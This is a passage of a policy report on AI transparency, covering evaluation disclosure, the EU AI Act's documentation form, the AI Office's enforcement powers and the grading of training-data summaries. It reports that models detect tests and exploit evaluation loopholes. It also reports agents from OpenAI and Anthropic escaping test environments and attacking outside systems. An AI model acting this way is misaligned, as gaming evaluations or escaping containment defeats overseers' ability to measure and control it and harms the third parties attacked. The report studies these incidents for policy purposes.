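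These are strong reasons for hiding questions, answers and attack methods, but not for hiding everything else. The Canadian institute itself wants transparency to be the default. It proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It would give more detail to trusted bodies, such as other governments, and tell the developer the specific weaknesses.

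Most of this would be safe to publish even for a sensitive test. An institute could disclose that it had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons for three weeks with safeguards removed, that it had found a serious problem, and whether the developer had fixed it. None of that would help anyone build a weapon. But it might embarrass the developer, which could then refuse access next time, a serious risk for institutes that depend on voluntary agreements. METR published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic while keeping the underlying evidence confidential, so an evaluator can do both when the company agrees in advance.

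Disclosing the date a voluntary testing framework takes effect poses no danger. By the Canadian institute's standard, the White House has withheld far more than is necessary for security.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition, which appeared in February. Its writers reviewed published research and did not test models themselves, so they had much the same gaps in information as other outsiders.

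The International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Training data may contain the test questions, and short tests leave out much of what happens in real work. A newer problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, a summary of the report, adds that models exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that businesses often judge the risks from benchmark results, suppliers' documents and small trials before they deploy AI widely.

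A model's awareness of testing can distort a result. Suppose a model recognises half of the tasks as tests and behaves safely in all of them, but behaves safely in only 60% of the others. Its measured score is 80%, but it behaves safely only 60% of the time in real use. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. In the network's agent test, an agent that was told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number did so, while advising that people use "such simulations" responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. More disclosure by developers wouldn't remove this problem, because their own tests have it too.

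The report also treats missing information as an obstacle to policy. Governments face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, harm may occur before they act. Companies could shorten the wait by sharing information they already hold.

The report describes the available measures and the evidence for them, but does not recommend particular policies. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks describing how they would respond as their models became more dangerous. The report also discusses external evaluation, incident reporting and layering safeguards so that one failure doesn't lead directly to harm. It identifies a trend towards more standardised disclosure in the Hiroshima framework, the EU's code of practice and a Chinese governance framework. Most of these measures were still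 voluntary when the report appeared, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some into law.

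## The European Union's code of practice and the AI Office's first requests for information

The European Union has gone further than the G7 or the network of institutes by making some disclosure compulsory. Its AI Act of 2024 covers every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, has had the power to demand information from them, and the Commission can fine those that refuse. But most of the documentation the Act requires from developers goes to officials or business customers rather than to the public.

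### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

- Keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see.
- Give downstream developers the information they need to understand the model and comply with the Act themselves.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

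Only the last of these requirements necessarily produces a public document. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The exemption covers both IBM's well-documented open models and open models whose developers disclose nothing about their data.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, which are models capable or influential enough to cause large-scale harm. This group normally includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyber attacks.

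These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. All 13 models in the 2025 index are older, so the law does not yet require their developers to document them, and some will probably be off the market before the 2027 deadline.

### How experts wrote the code, and who signed it

The Act lists the subjects the documentation must cover but leaves much of the detail open, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice. Thirteen of them led four working groups and took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, small firms, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, according to The Decoder. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist, chaired the work on transparency.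 Her vice-chair was Rishi Bommasani, who had helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, dates the code's first draft to 14 November 2024 in its entry *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The third draft of the transparency chapter, *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Section* (2025), introduced a standard form for the documentation. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models pose a systemic risk.

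Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find and defend its own way of meeting them. The Commission has indicated that it may take tougher action against such companies, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

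*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, objecting that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek, AI21 Labs and Midjourney are not on the list either.

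Kaplan's second complaint has some merit when applied to the safety chapter. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, and must not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. The Act does not spell out this access requirement. His complaint about uncertainty is also fair. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is an entire study on how to interpret a single commitment about who in a company is responsible for managing risk.

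Neither complaint is convincing for the transparency chapter, which is mostly a form for recording information listed in the Act's annexes. Meta has to document its new models' size, training computation and energy use whether or not it signs the code.

### The documentation form

Under the transparency chapter, a developer documents a model by the time it goes on sale in the EU, keeps the documentation up to date and stores old versions for ten years. The form marks each entry for one or more of three audiences: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI products, and downstream developers. The table summarises the form from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025).

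| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of developer and model, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| General architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
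| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Other assets released, such as data or code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permitted and intended uses, suitable products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for integration, hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |
| Training method and the reasons for it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data and where they came from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
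| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subjects, regions and languages in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal content, unlawful use of personal data and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | Range | No |
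| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training, computation needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

The form recommends only 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process. The developer indicates the origin of the data by ticking boxes such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. A downstream developer can therefore learn that a model's training data included private datasets from third parties, but not which ones. If a developer cannot estimate its energy use because a cloud company hasn't supplied the necessary information, it may write "N/A" but should state what is missing.

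The form has no entry for test results or train-test overlap. The closest entries cover the data used for testing, such as its size and how the developer obtained it. A developer whose model does not pose a systemic risk can therefore complete the form without disclosing how well the model performs. For the most advanced models, the safety chapter requires developers to include the results in a separate report to the AI Office before release. The report also describes the risks, the safeguards and any external evaluations. Developers have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to reduce the risks.

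Officials receive entries from the completed form only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it may ask only for entries that it strictly needs at the time. National authorities must go through the AI Office, and both must keep trade secrets confidential. Downstream developers should receive the entries meant for them without asking, and answers to necessary further questions within 14 days. The public has no right to any entries, although the code encourages model developers to consider publishing them.

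Several entries on the form, including those on data size, computation and energy, closely resemble indicators in the index that Bommasani helped create. The index gives a point only for public disclosure, so a developer could complete the form and still score zero on these indicators.

### One figure and four audiences

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training takes

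6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The AI Office can ask for this number to two significant figures and for the method behind it. It can also obtain the number of parameters and tokens and repeat the calculation, adjusting it if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. It can then compare the result with the chip-days the developer reports. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so this model should have needed about 700,000 chip-days. If the developer reported 200,000, officials would have good reason to question it. Officials still can't see the computers, but a developer that wanted to understate its computation would have to falsify several figures consistently.

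A national authority learns only that training took about 10²⁵ operations, and it would see the same figure for a model trained with half as many. The other entries help a little, because the authority could use the range for the model's size (100 to 500 billion parameters) and the amount of data, given to one significant figure, to estimate that training took between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The form has no rule for rounding to an order of magnitude, so a developer could report 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold for systemic risk, as either 10²⁴ or 10²⁵.

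Downstream developers receive the range for the model's size but not the amount of computation used to train it, even though that figure can affect their own legal position. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. In this example, a third is 8 × 10²⁴ operations. A firm that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it has to use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If such a firm used 5 × 10²⁴ operations, it would take on those duties only because it lacked the original figure. Few firms modify models on this scale, but the original developer could easily prevent the problem by giving them the figure.

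The public learns nothing from the form. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list would not show whether a model had used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations or ten times as many.

### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, the AI Office could ask for information but could not punish a refusal. According to the Chinese news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the Act now lets the Office demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), require changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. In serious cases, the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the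 market.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets detailed rules for evaluations. Officials can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. They can also appoint outside experts, after considering whether those experts had a contract with any developer in the previous twelve months. A developer that refused the Commission access would risk a fine, whereas METR has no such right of access at Anthropic.

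The rules also protect developers. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can act faster in an emergency, for instance by keeping a model off the market based on a provisional finding.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety in June 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent scientists, including Bengio and Miles Brundage, advises the Office.

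The AI Office has also opened channels for public complaints, for downstream developers who don't get the information they need, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful for detecting false answers, because an employee can know that a figure is wrong even when it looks plausible to an official.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative, and inferred from the requests that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk also received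 questions about their duties under Article 55.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described two sets of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published a summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions on the subject. Some developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about safety. Virkkunen did not name them or say how many there were, so the total number of recipients is unknown. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

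The safety questions covered several subjects:

- How developers prevent people, or an AI system, from stealing a model.
- How much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.
- How they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Answers to the second question could fill a gap. METR can describe its own access to Anthropic and a few other companies, but only a regulator can make every leading developer disclose which outsiders test its models and whether it follows their advice. The answers would be even more useful if the Commission published a comparison.

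The AI Office usually starts with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers, such as requests for information, when these do not settle its concerns, according to Wilson Sonsini. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to respond, Euractiv reports. Refusing to answer is an offence in itself, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can therefore punish a company for not answering without proving that it broke the copyright or safety rules. This power is the main thing the OECD lacks when a company gives a vague answer, or none at all, in the Hiroshima framework.

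### The escaped agents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how far these powers reach. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, Claude broke into the systems of three outside organisations during Anthropic's security tests. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

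The Commission's tone soon hardened. On 31 July senior officials said only that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

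By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel that day that the first requests had also covered whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

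Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as the first test of the Act's limits. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If these lawyers are right, the AI Office has no authority over a model that a company is still testing, even if the model escapes and attacks someone else's computers.

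One reply is that the exemption ends once a model is on the market, so a company can't rely on it for tests of a model that customers are already using. The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved and when they went on the market. A weaker reply is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agent was inside another company's systems. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accident poorly.

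The AI Office has another argument that does not depend on those dates. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU, and Article 55 requires them to keep those models secure and reduce their risks. How a company contains a model in testing is evidence of how well it manages such risks in general. So the AI Office can probably demand an explanation even if a court later decides that the escape itself was exempt. A fine for the escape would be much harder to defend than a fine for refusing to explain it. Both companies have also signed the safety chapter, which commits developers to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

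In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined either company or ordered an evaluation of their models, and it had not published the companies' answers.

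### Telling the regulator or telling everyone

The EU's approach has already changed what developers must be willing to disclose to regulators. OpenAI keeps the size of its flagship models secret from the public, but by signing the code it has agreed to give the AI Office that number on request. Public pressure probably could not have achieved this. Unlike readers of a system card, officials can also compare the figure with others, demand access to the model and punish a false answer.

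This approach is weak because it depends entirely on the AI Office. The completed forms stay with the developers until an official has a specific reason to ask for an entry, and officials may not know what to ask about. If the AI Office asks poor questions or accepts a poor answer, nobody else can notice. Thirty-six evaluators can't closely examine every advanced model sold in Europe. Uuk describes a similar concern in an open letter from three civil society groups, whose signatories include Stuart Russell. The Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, so the groups ask the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about matters such as computation and evaluation results.

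Public disclosure would let many more people look for mistakes, but developers would give less detailed answers. This trade-off is partly avoidable, because some entries on the form need less secrecy than others.

The version for national authorities would be a good basis for a public one. It gives an order of magnitude for the computation, a range for the model's size and one significant figure for the amount of data. These numbers would be of almost no use to a rival, but researchers could use them to check whether the Commission's list of models with systemic risk looked complete, and buyers could compare models from different developers. The longer descriptions of training methods could remain confidential. Authors would gain little, because the form doesn't name the works a developer used, and would still have to rely on the separate summary of training data.

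In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can already publish information that a company considers confidential if it finds that the information is not really secret or that a greater interest justifies disclosure. The company has a week to object, and the Commission must give reasons if it then publishes anyway. But these rules are for formal proceedings, so the answers to the August requests may never become public this way.

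The Commission could immediately publish how many safety requests it sent, what questions it asked, how many companies answered on time and which ones did not. None of this would reveal how anyone trains a model, and the companies that answered fully would probably welcome it.

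## The European Union's public summaries of training data

The training-content summary required by Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act is public, unlike the documentation form. It must be "sufficiently detailed" to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights, while taking account of trade secrets.

Developers have to use a template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries began. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and the rules for completing it. More than 430 people and organisations responded to a consultation in 2024, and 111 later commented on the AI Office's proposed approach.

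The summary is due by the time a model goes on sale in the EU and should appear on the developer's website and wherever else the developer distributes the model. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. If they can't recover some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they have to state and justify the gaps. The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but it does not check whether the developer used particular works.

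### What developers fill in

The template begins with the names of the developer and model, the release date and any existing model that the new one modifies. A firm that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added. The developer then ticks a size range for each kind of material.

| Material | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
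| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

These ranges are too broad to distinguish between most current models. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same range for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date of the newest data.

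The second part covers the sources. Public datasets are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to the "large" ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of one kind, such as text, used in training. It can describe the rest in general terms. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, although it consists of copied web pages.

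For licensed data, the developer states only whether it has commercial agreements with rights holders and what kinds of material the agreements cover. The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about the agreements because they signed them. A publisher that signed one does know, but the freelance writers whose articles it licensed may not. Developers name private datasets from other sources, such as data brokers, only if their use of those datasets is already public.

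A developer that scraped websites itself, or paid someone else to do so, gives much more detail. It names its crawlers and describes their behavior, such as whether they respect paywalls. It also gives the dates of collection, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Developers state whether they trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from their other products, and name those products. For synthetic data, they name the models that generated it if those models are on the market, and describe any others. A separate category covers other sources, such as scanned books and examples written by paid workers.

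In the last part, on data processing, developers describe how they respected rights holders' opt-outs from data mining and how they removed illegal content. EU copyright law generally allows companies to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. Website owners often opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid.

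The template does not require developers to disclose the proportions of the data mixture, the exact sizes, the names of licensing partners, the individual works or the details of their filters. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain not on the published list, but this is voluntary.

### A summary for an invented model

Suppose a large European company trains a model called Heron on text and images. The table compares what the company knows with the minimum it would have to publish.

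| Part | What the company knows | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 trillion tokens, 300 million images | Over 10 trillion tokens, 1 million to 1 billion images |
| Public text datasets | Common Crawl (7.2 trillion tokens), computer code (600 billion), books (150 billion), small datasets (50 billion) | Names of and links to Common Crawl and the code dataset, a general description of the rest |
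| Public image datasets | One dataset of 200 million images | Its name and a link |
| Licensed data | 100 billion tokens from three newspaper groups | "Yes", text |
| Private data | 40 million photographs from a broker | A general description |
| Scraped websites | 5 trillion tokens and 60 million images from 2 million domains | The crawler's name and behaviour, dates, types of site, 200,000 domains |
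| User data | 300 billion tokens of conversations | "Yes", and the name of the company's chatbot |
| Synthetic data | 600 billion tokens from two models on the market | The names of both models |
| Processing | Every filter and its settings | A description of opt-outs and the removal of illegal content |

The company used 8 trillion tokens of public text, so a text dataset is "large" if it has more than 240 billion tokens. The book dataset falls below this threshold, so the company would not have to name it, even though it would contain 1.5 million books at roughly 100,000 tokens each, more than seven times as many as Books3.

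A regional newspaper that finds its domain on the list knows that the company copied its site and used some of the content for training. It can compare the collection dates with the date it opted out, and then complain, ask for payment or sue. It doesn't learn which articles the company used or how many.

If the newspaper's domain is missing, the company may never have scraped it, or the domain may be among the 1.8 million that the company did not have to list. The articles may also have come from Common Crawl. The newspaper can search Common Crawl's public index for its own pages, but it can't tell whether those pages passed the company's filters. If a small firm had made Heron, the list would have only 1,000 domains, and a regional newspaper would almost certainly not be on it.

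An illustrator who posts her work on a large portfolio site learns little from seeing that site on the list, because it may hold millions of other people's pictures. Whether her own website appears could depend on how the company measures the amount of content. WilmerHale's blog post *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that the Commission did not specify whether to use file size, tokens or another measure. Five hundred illustrations of 2 megabytes each take up as much space as 200,000 articles of 5 kilobytes, but contain hardly any text. Her best chance of finding her work is in the public image dataset, which she can download and search, though finding it there won't tell her whether the company kept it.

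A researcher who suspects that Heron saw the questions in a popular test can search Common Crawl and the code dataset, which together supplied 56% of the text, but the questions could also be in the other 44%. A researcher studying how well the model serves Maltese speakers can learn that the data included Maltese, but not whether it made up one token in a thousand or one in a million.

### How the summaries are graded

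*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade real summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which publishes the grades on a tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*. Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study.

Each summary receives a transparency grade, which reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, which reflects whether people can easily access and understand it. The researchers break these qualities down into 242 questions and give one point for a sufficient answer, half a point for a partial one and nothing for an insufficient one.

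The researchers multiply each result by a weight from 1 to 25, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*. The release date has a weight of 1 and the developer's name has a weight of 5. Four questions about the list of scraped domains have a weight of 25 each: whether the developer provides the list, whether it is accurate, whether it is easy to access and whether it is easy to read. The researchers then divide the total by the highest possible score on the questions that apply. A summary needs 95% for an A+, 80% for a B+, 60% for a C+ and 40% for a D+, and anything below 25% is an F.

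Blankvoort and colleagues assume that an answer is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a well-written false answer could get full marks. One person scored each summary and another checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than the Foundation Model Transparency Index's use of two independent scorers. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgement and that they have not yet tested the method with rights holders. They also count optional questions, so a developer can lose points without breaking any rule.

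### The tracker's results

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries, including a Microsoft document that was not labelled as one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, and criticised the leading developers in March in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The count had risen to 39 by 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its powers, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December it was 80, and the lab had graded 64 and was still assessing the rest. The prospect of fines probably contributed to the increase, although developers also released many new models during the year.

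The lab has also listed 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it could not find one. Fourteen are from Google, six from Anthropic and four each from OpenAI and IBM. The lab found no summary from IBM or Writer, the two highest scorers in the 2025 index. IBM evidently has the information, because it answered nearly all of the index's questions about its data.

This list is preliminary. The lab has to judge whether each model is general enough, probably used enough computing power, and is on the EU market as a commercial product. It may also have missed some summaries, since developers publish them in different places. At least one entry, Writer's Palmyra X5, looks doubtful because the model was already on sale in May 2025, so its summary may not be due until August 2027.

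The table gives the grades for selected models, with percentages from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ (97%) | A+ (97%) |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A (90%) | A+ (97%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ (66%) | D+ (47%) |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ (60%) | C (53%) |
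| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C (58%) | D+ (49%) |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C (53%) | D+ (48%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ (43%) | D+ (41%) |

Pleias is a French start-up, and Apertus is the fully open model from the Swiss public consortium. Microsoft's Phi-4 got the lowest grades, a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary.

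The leading developers' summaries have similar gaps. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) evaluation, for instance, finds that Anthropic describes its crawlers adequately but names no dataset except Common Crawl. It also finds that Anthropic doesn't list the products that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data.

The most important gap is the list of scraped domains. Under the lab's weights, a summary without a usable list can score at most 51% for usefulness in the section on scraped data. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek scored above 39% there. Apparently, none of the six has published a usable list, although the template requires one and a newspaper would look there first.

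### Apertus and GPT-6 Astra

The summary for Apertus v1.5 shows how much a developer can disclose. In the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the developers tick a range for the amount of text and also give the figure, 17 trillion tokens. They name, describe and link to 18 large datasets, six each for text, audio and images, and give the licence for each. They also link to a full list of the smaller datasets and to code for preparing the data, though they had not yet released some of the code for the new version. They used no licensed, private or user data.

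Their treatment of opt-outs is unusually generous to website owners. They identified sites that had opted out of common AI crawlers by January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from copies of the web going back to 2013. If a newspaper opted out in 2024, they would also have removed articles that a crawler had copied ten years earlier. They used the same list for the new version, so they may have missed sites that opted out after January 2025.

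The developers answered "yes" to the questions about crawlers and synthetic data but gave no further details, such as the names of the crawlers, the domains or the models that generated the synthetic data. The lab still gave them 80% for transparency and 100% for usefulness on scraped data, and 100% for transparency on synthetic data. It may have decided that the remaining questions did not apply, though it gave Anthropic, which also did not name its synthetic-data models, only 51% for transparency in that section.

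The overall grades for Apertus v1.5, a B+ and an A+, therefore look somewhat generous. The AI Accountability Lab had discussed the first version with the Swiss developers and called their summary a role model in *Updates from Providers!* (2026). Even so, anyone can download most of the data and search it for a particular work, which makes up for many of the missing answers.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is much less informative. Where the template requires a list of domains, OpenAI gives only types of website. It dates its scraped data from about March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was not founded until December 2015. OpenAI does not explain whether the earliest pages came from someone else's crawler or the dates refer to when the pages were published.

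The question about commercial licences offers only yes or no. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may include the right to display content, access to non-public archives, or both. A journalist whose newspaper has a deal with OpenAI can't tell from this answer whether the company trained on the paper's archive.

The answers about user data are confusing too. OpenAI answered "no" to the question about people's interactions with the model and "yes" to the one about its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. It probably took "the model" to mean only GPT-6 Astra, which the public had not yet used. A reader who saw only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on conversations.

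Some of the answers are useful. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it by name. OpenAI also says it uses the US government's list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude, which authors could cite if they found material from one of those sites in its models.

An answer can get a high grade while containing little information. OpenAI describes its private datasets as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", which gives outsiders almost no information, yet it scored 100% for usefulness in that section. The score appears to depend only on whether an ordinary reader could understand the description. Readers who care about one type of data therefore need the answers as well as the grades.

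### Whether less contested data explains the high grades

Small and public developers may score well partly because they have less to explain. Pleias answered "no" to whole categories of data in its best-graded summary, and so did the Swiss developers. A "no" removes the follow-up questions from both the score and the highest possible score, so a company that doesn't train on its users' conversations, for example, can't lose points for describing them poorly.

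Bria AI, which makes image models, is the clearest case. It received a B+ and an A+ for Bria 3.2, which it trained only on licensed data. Licensing may be fair to the artists, but the template requires very little information about licensed data, so the grades do not mean that Bria disclosed much about the pictures it used.

A fairer comparison uses only the section on public datasets, which all of the developers below had to complete.

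| Summary | Transparency on public datasets | Usefulness on public datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias (Baguettotron and Monad) | 100% | 100% |
| Apertus | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 41% | 44% |
| Muse Spark | 32% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 0% |

The gap is just as wide here, so the easier questions can't fully explain it. Public datasets are also the hardest to defend as trade secrets, because competitors can already download them.

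Legal risk could still account for some of the difference, even though every developer faces the same questions. A public dataset can contain pirated books, as Meta found after it named Books3. The Swiss developers chose datasets with permissive licences and removed sites that had opted out, so they could name their sources with less fear of a lawsuit. But the Apertus data still includes a great deal of ordinary web text whose authors never gave explicit permission, and the developers named those sources too.

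A company's size explains the grades less well. Midjourney is small and received a D and a D+, while Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies, received a B and a C+ for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and gives away some of its training data, including two of the datasets in Apertus, so it has less reason to hide what it used. The high grades probably reflect safer data, a commitment to openness and a business that doesn't depend on secrecy.

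### Too coarse or too revealing

Many rights holders consider the template too weak. The European Federation of Journalists (2025) accused the Commission of caving in to Big Tech at authors' expense. The Law Society Gazette's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* says more mildly that the template may disappoint people who want to identify and license specific works.

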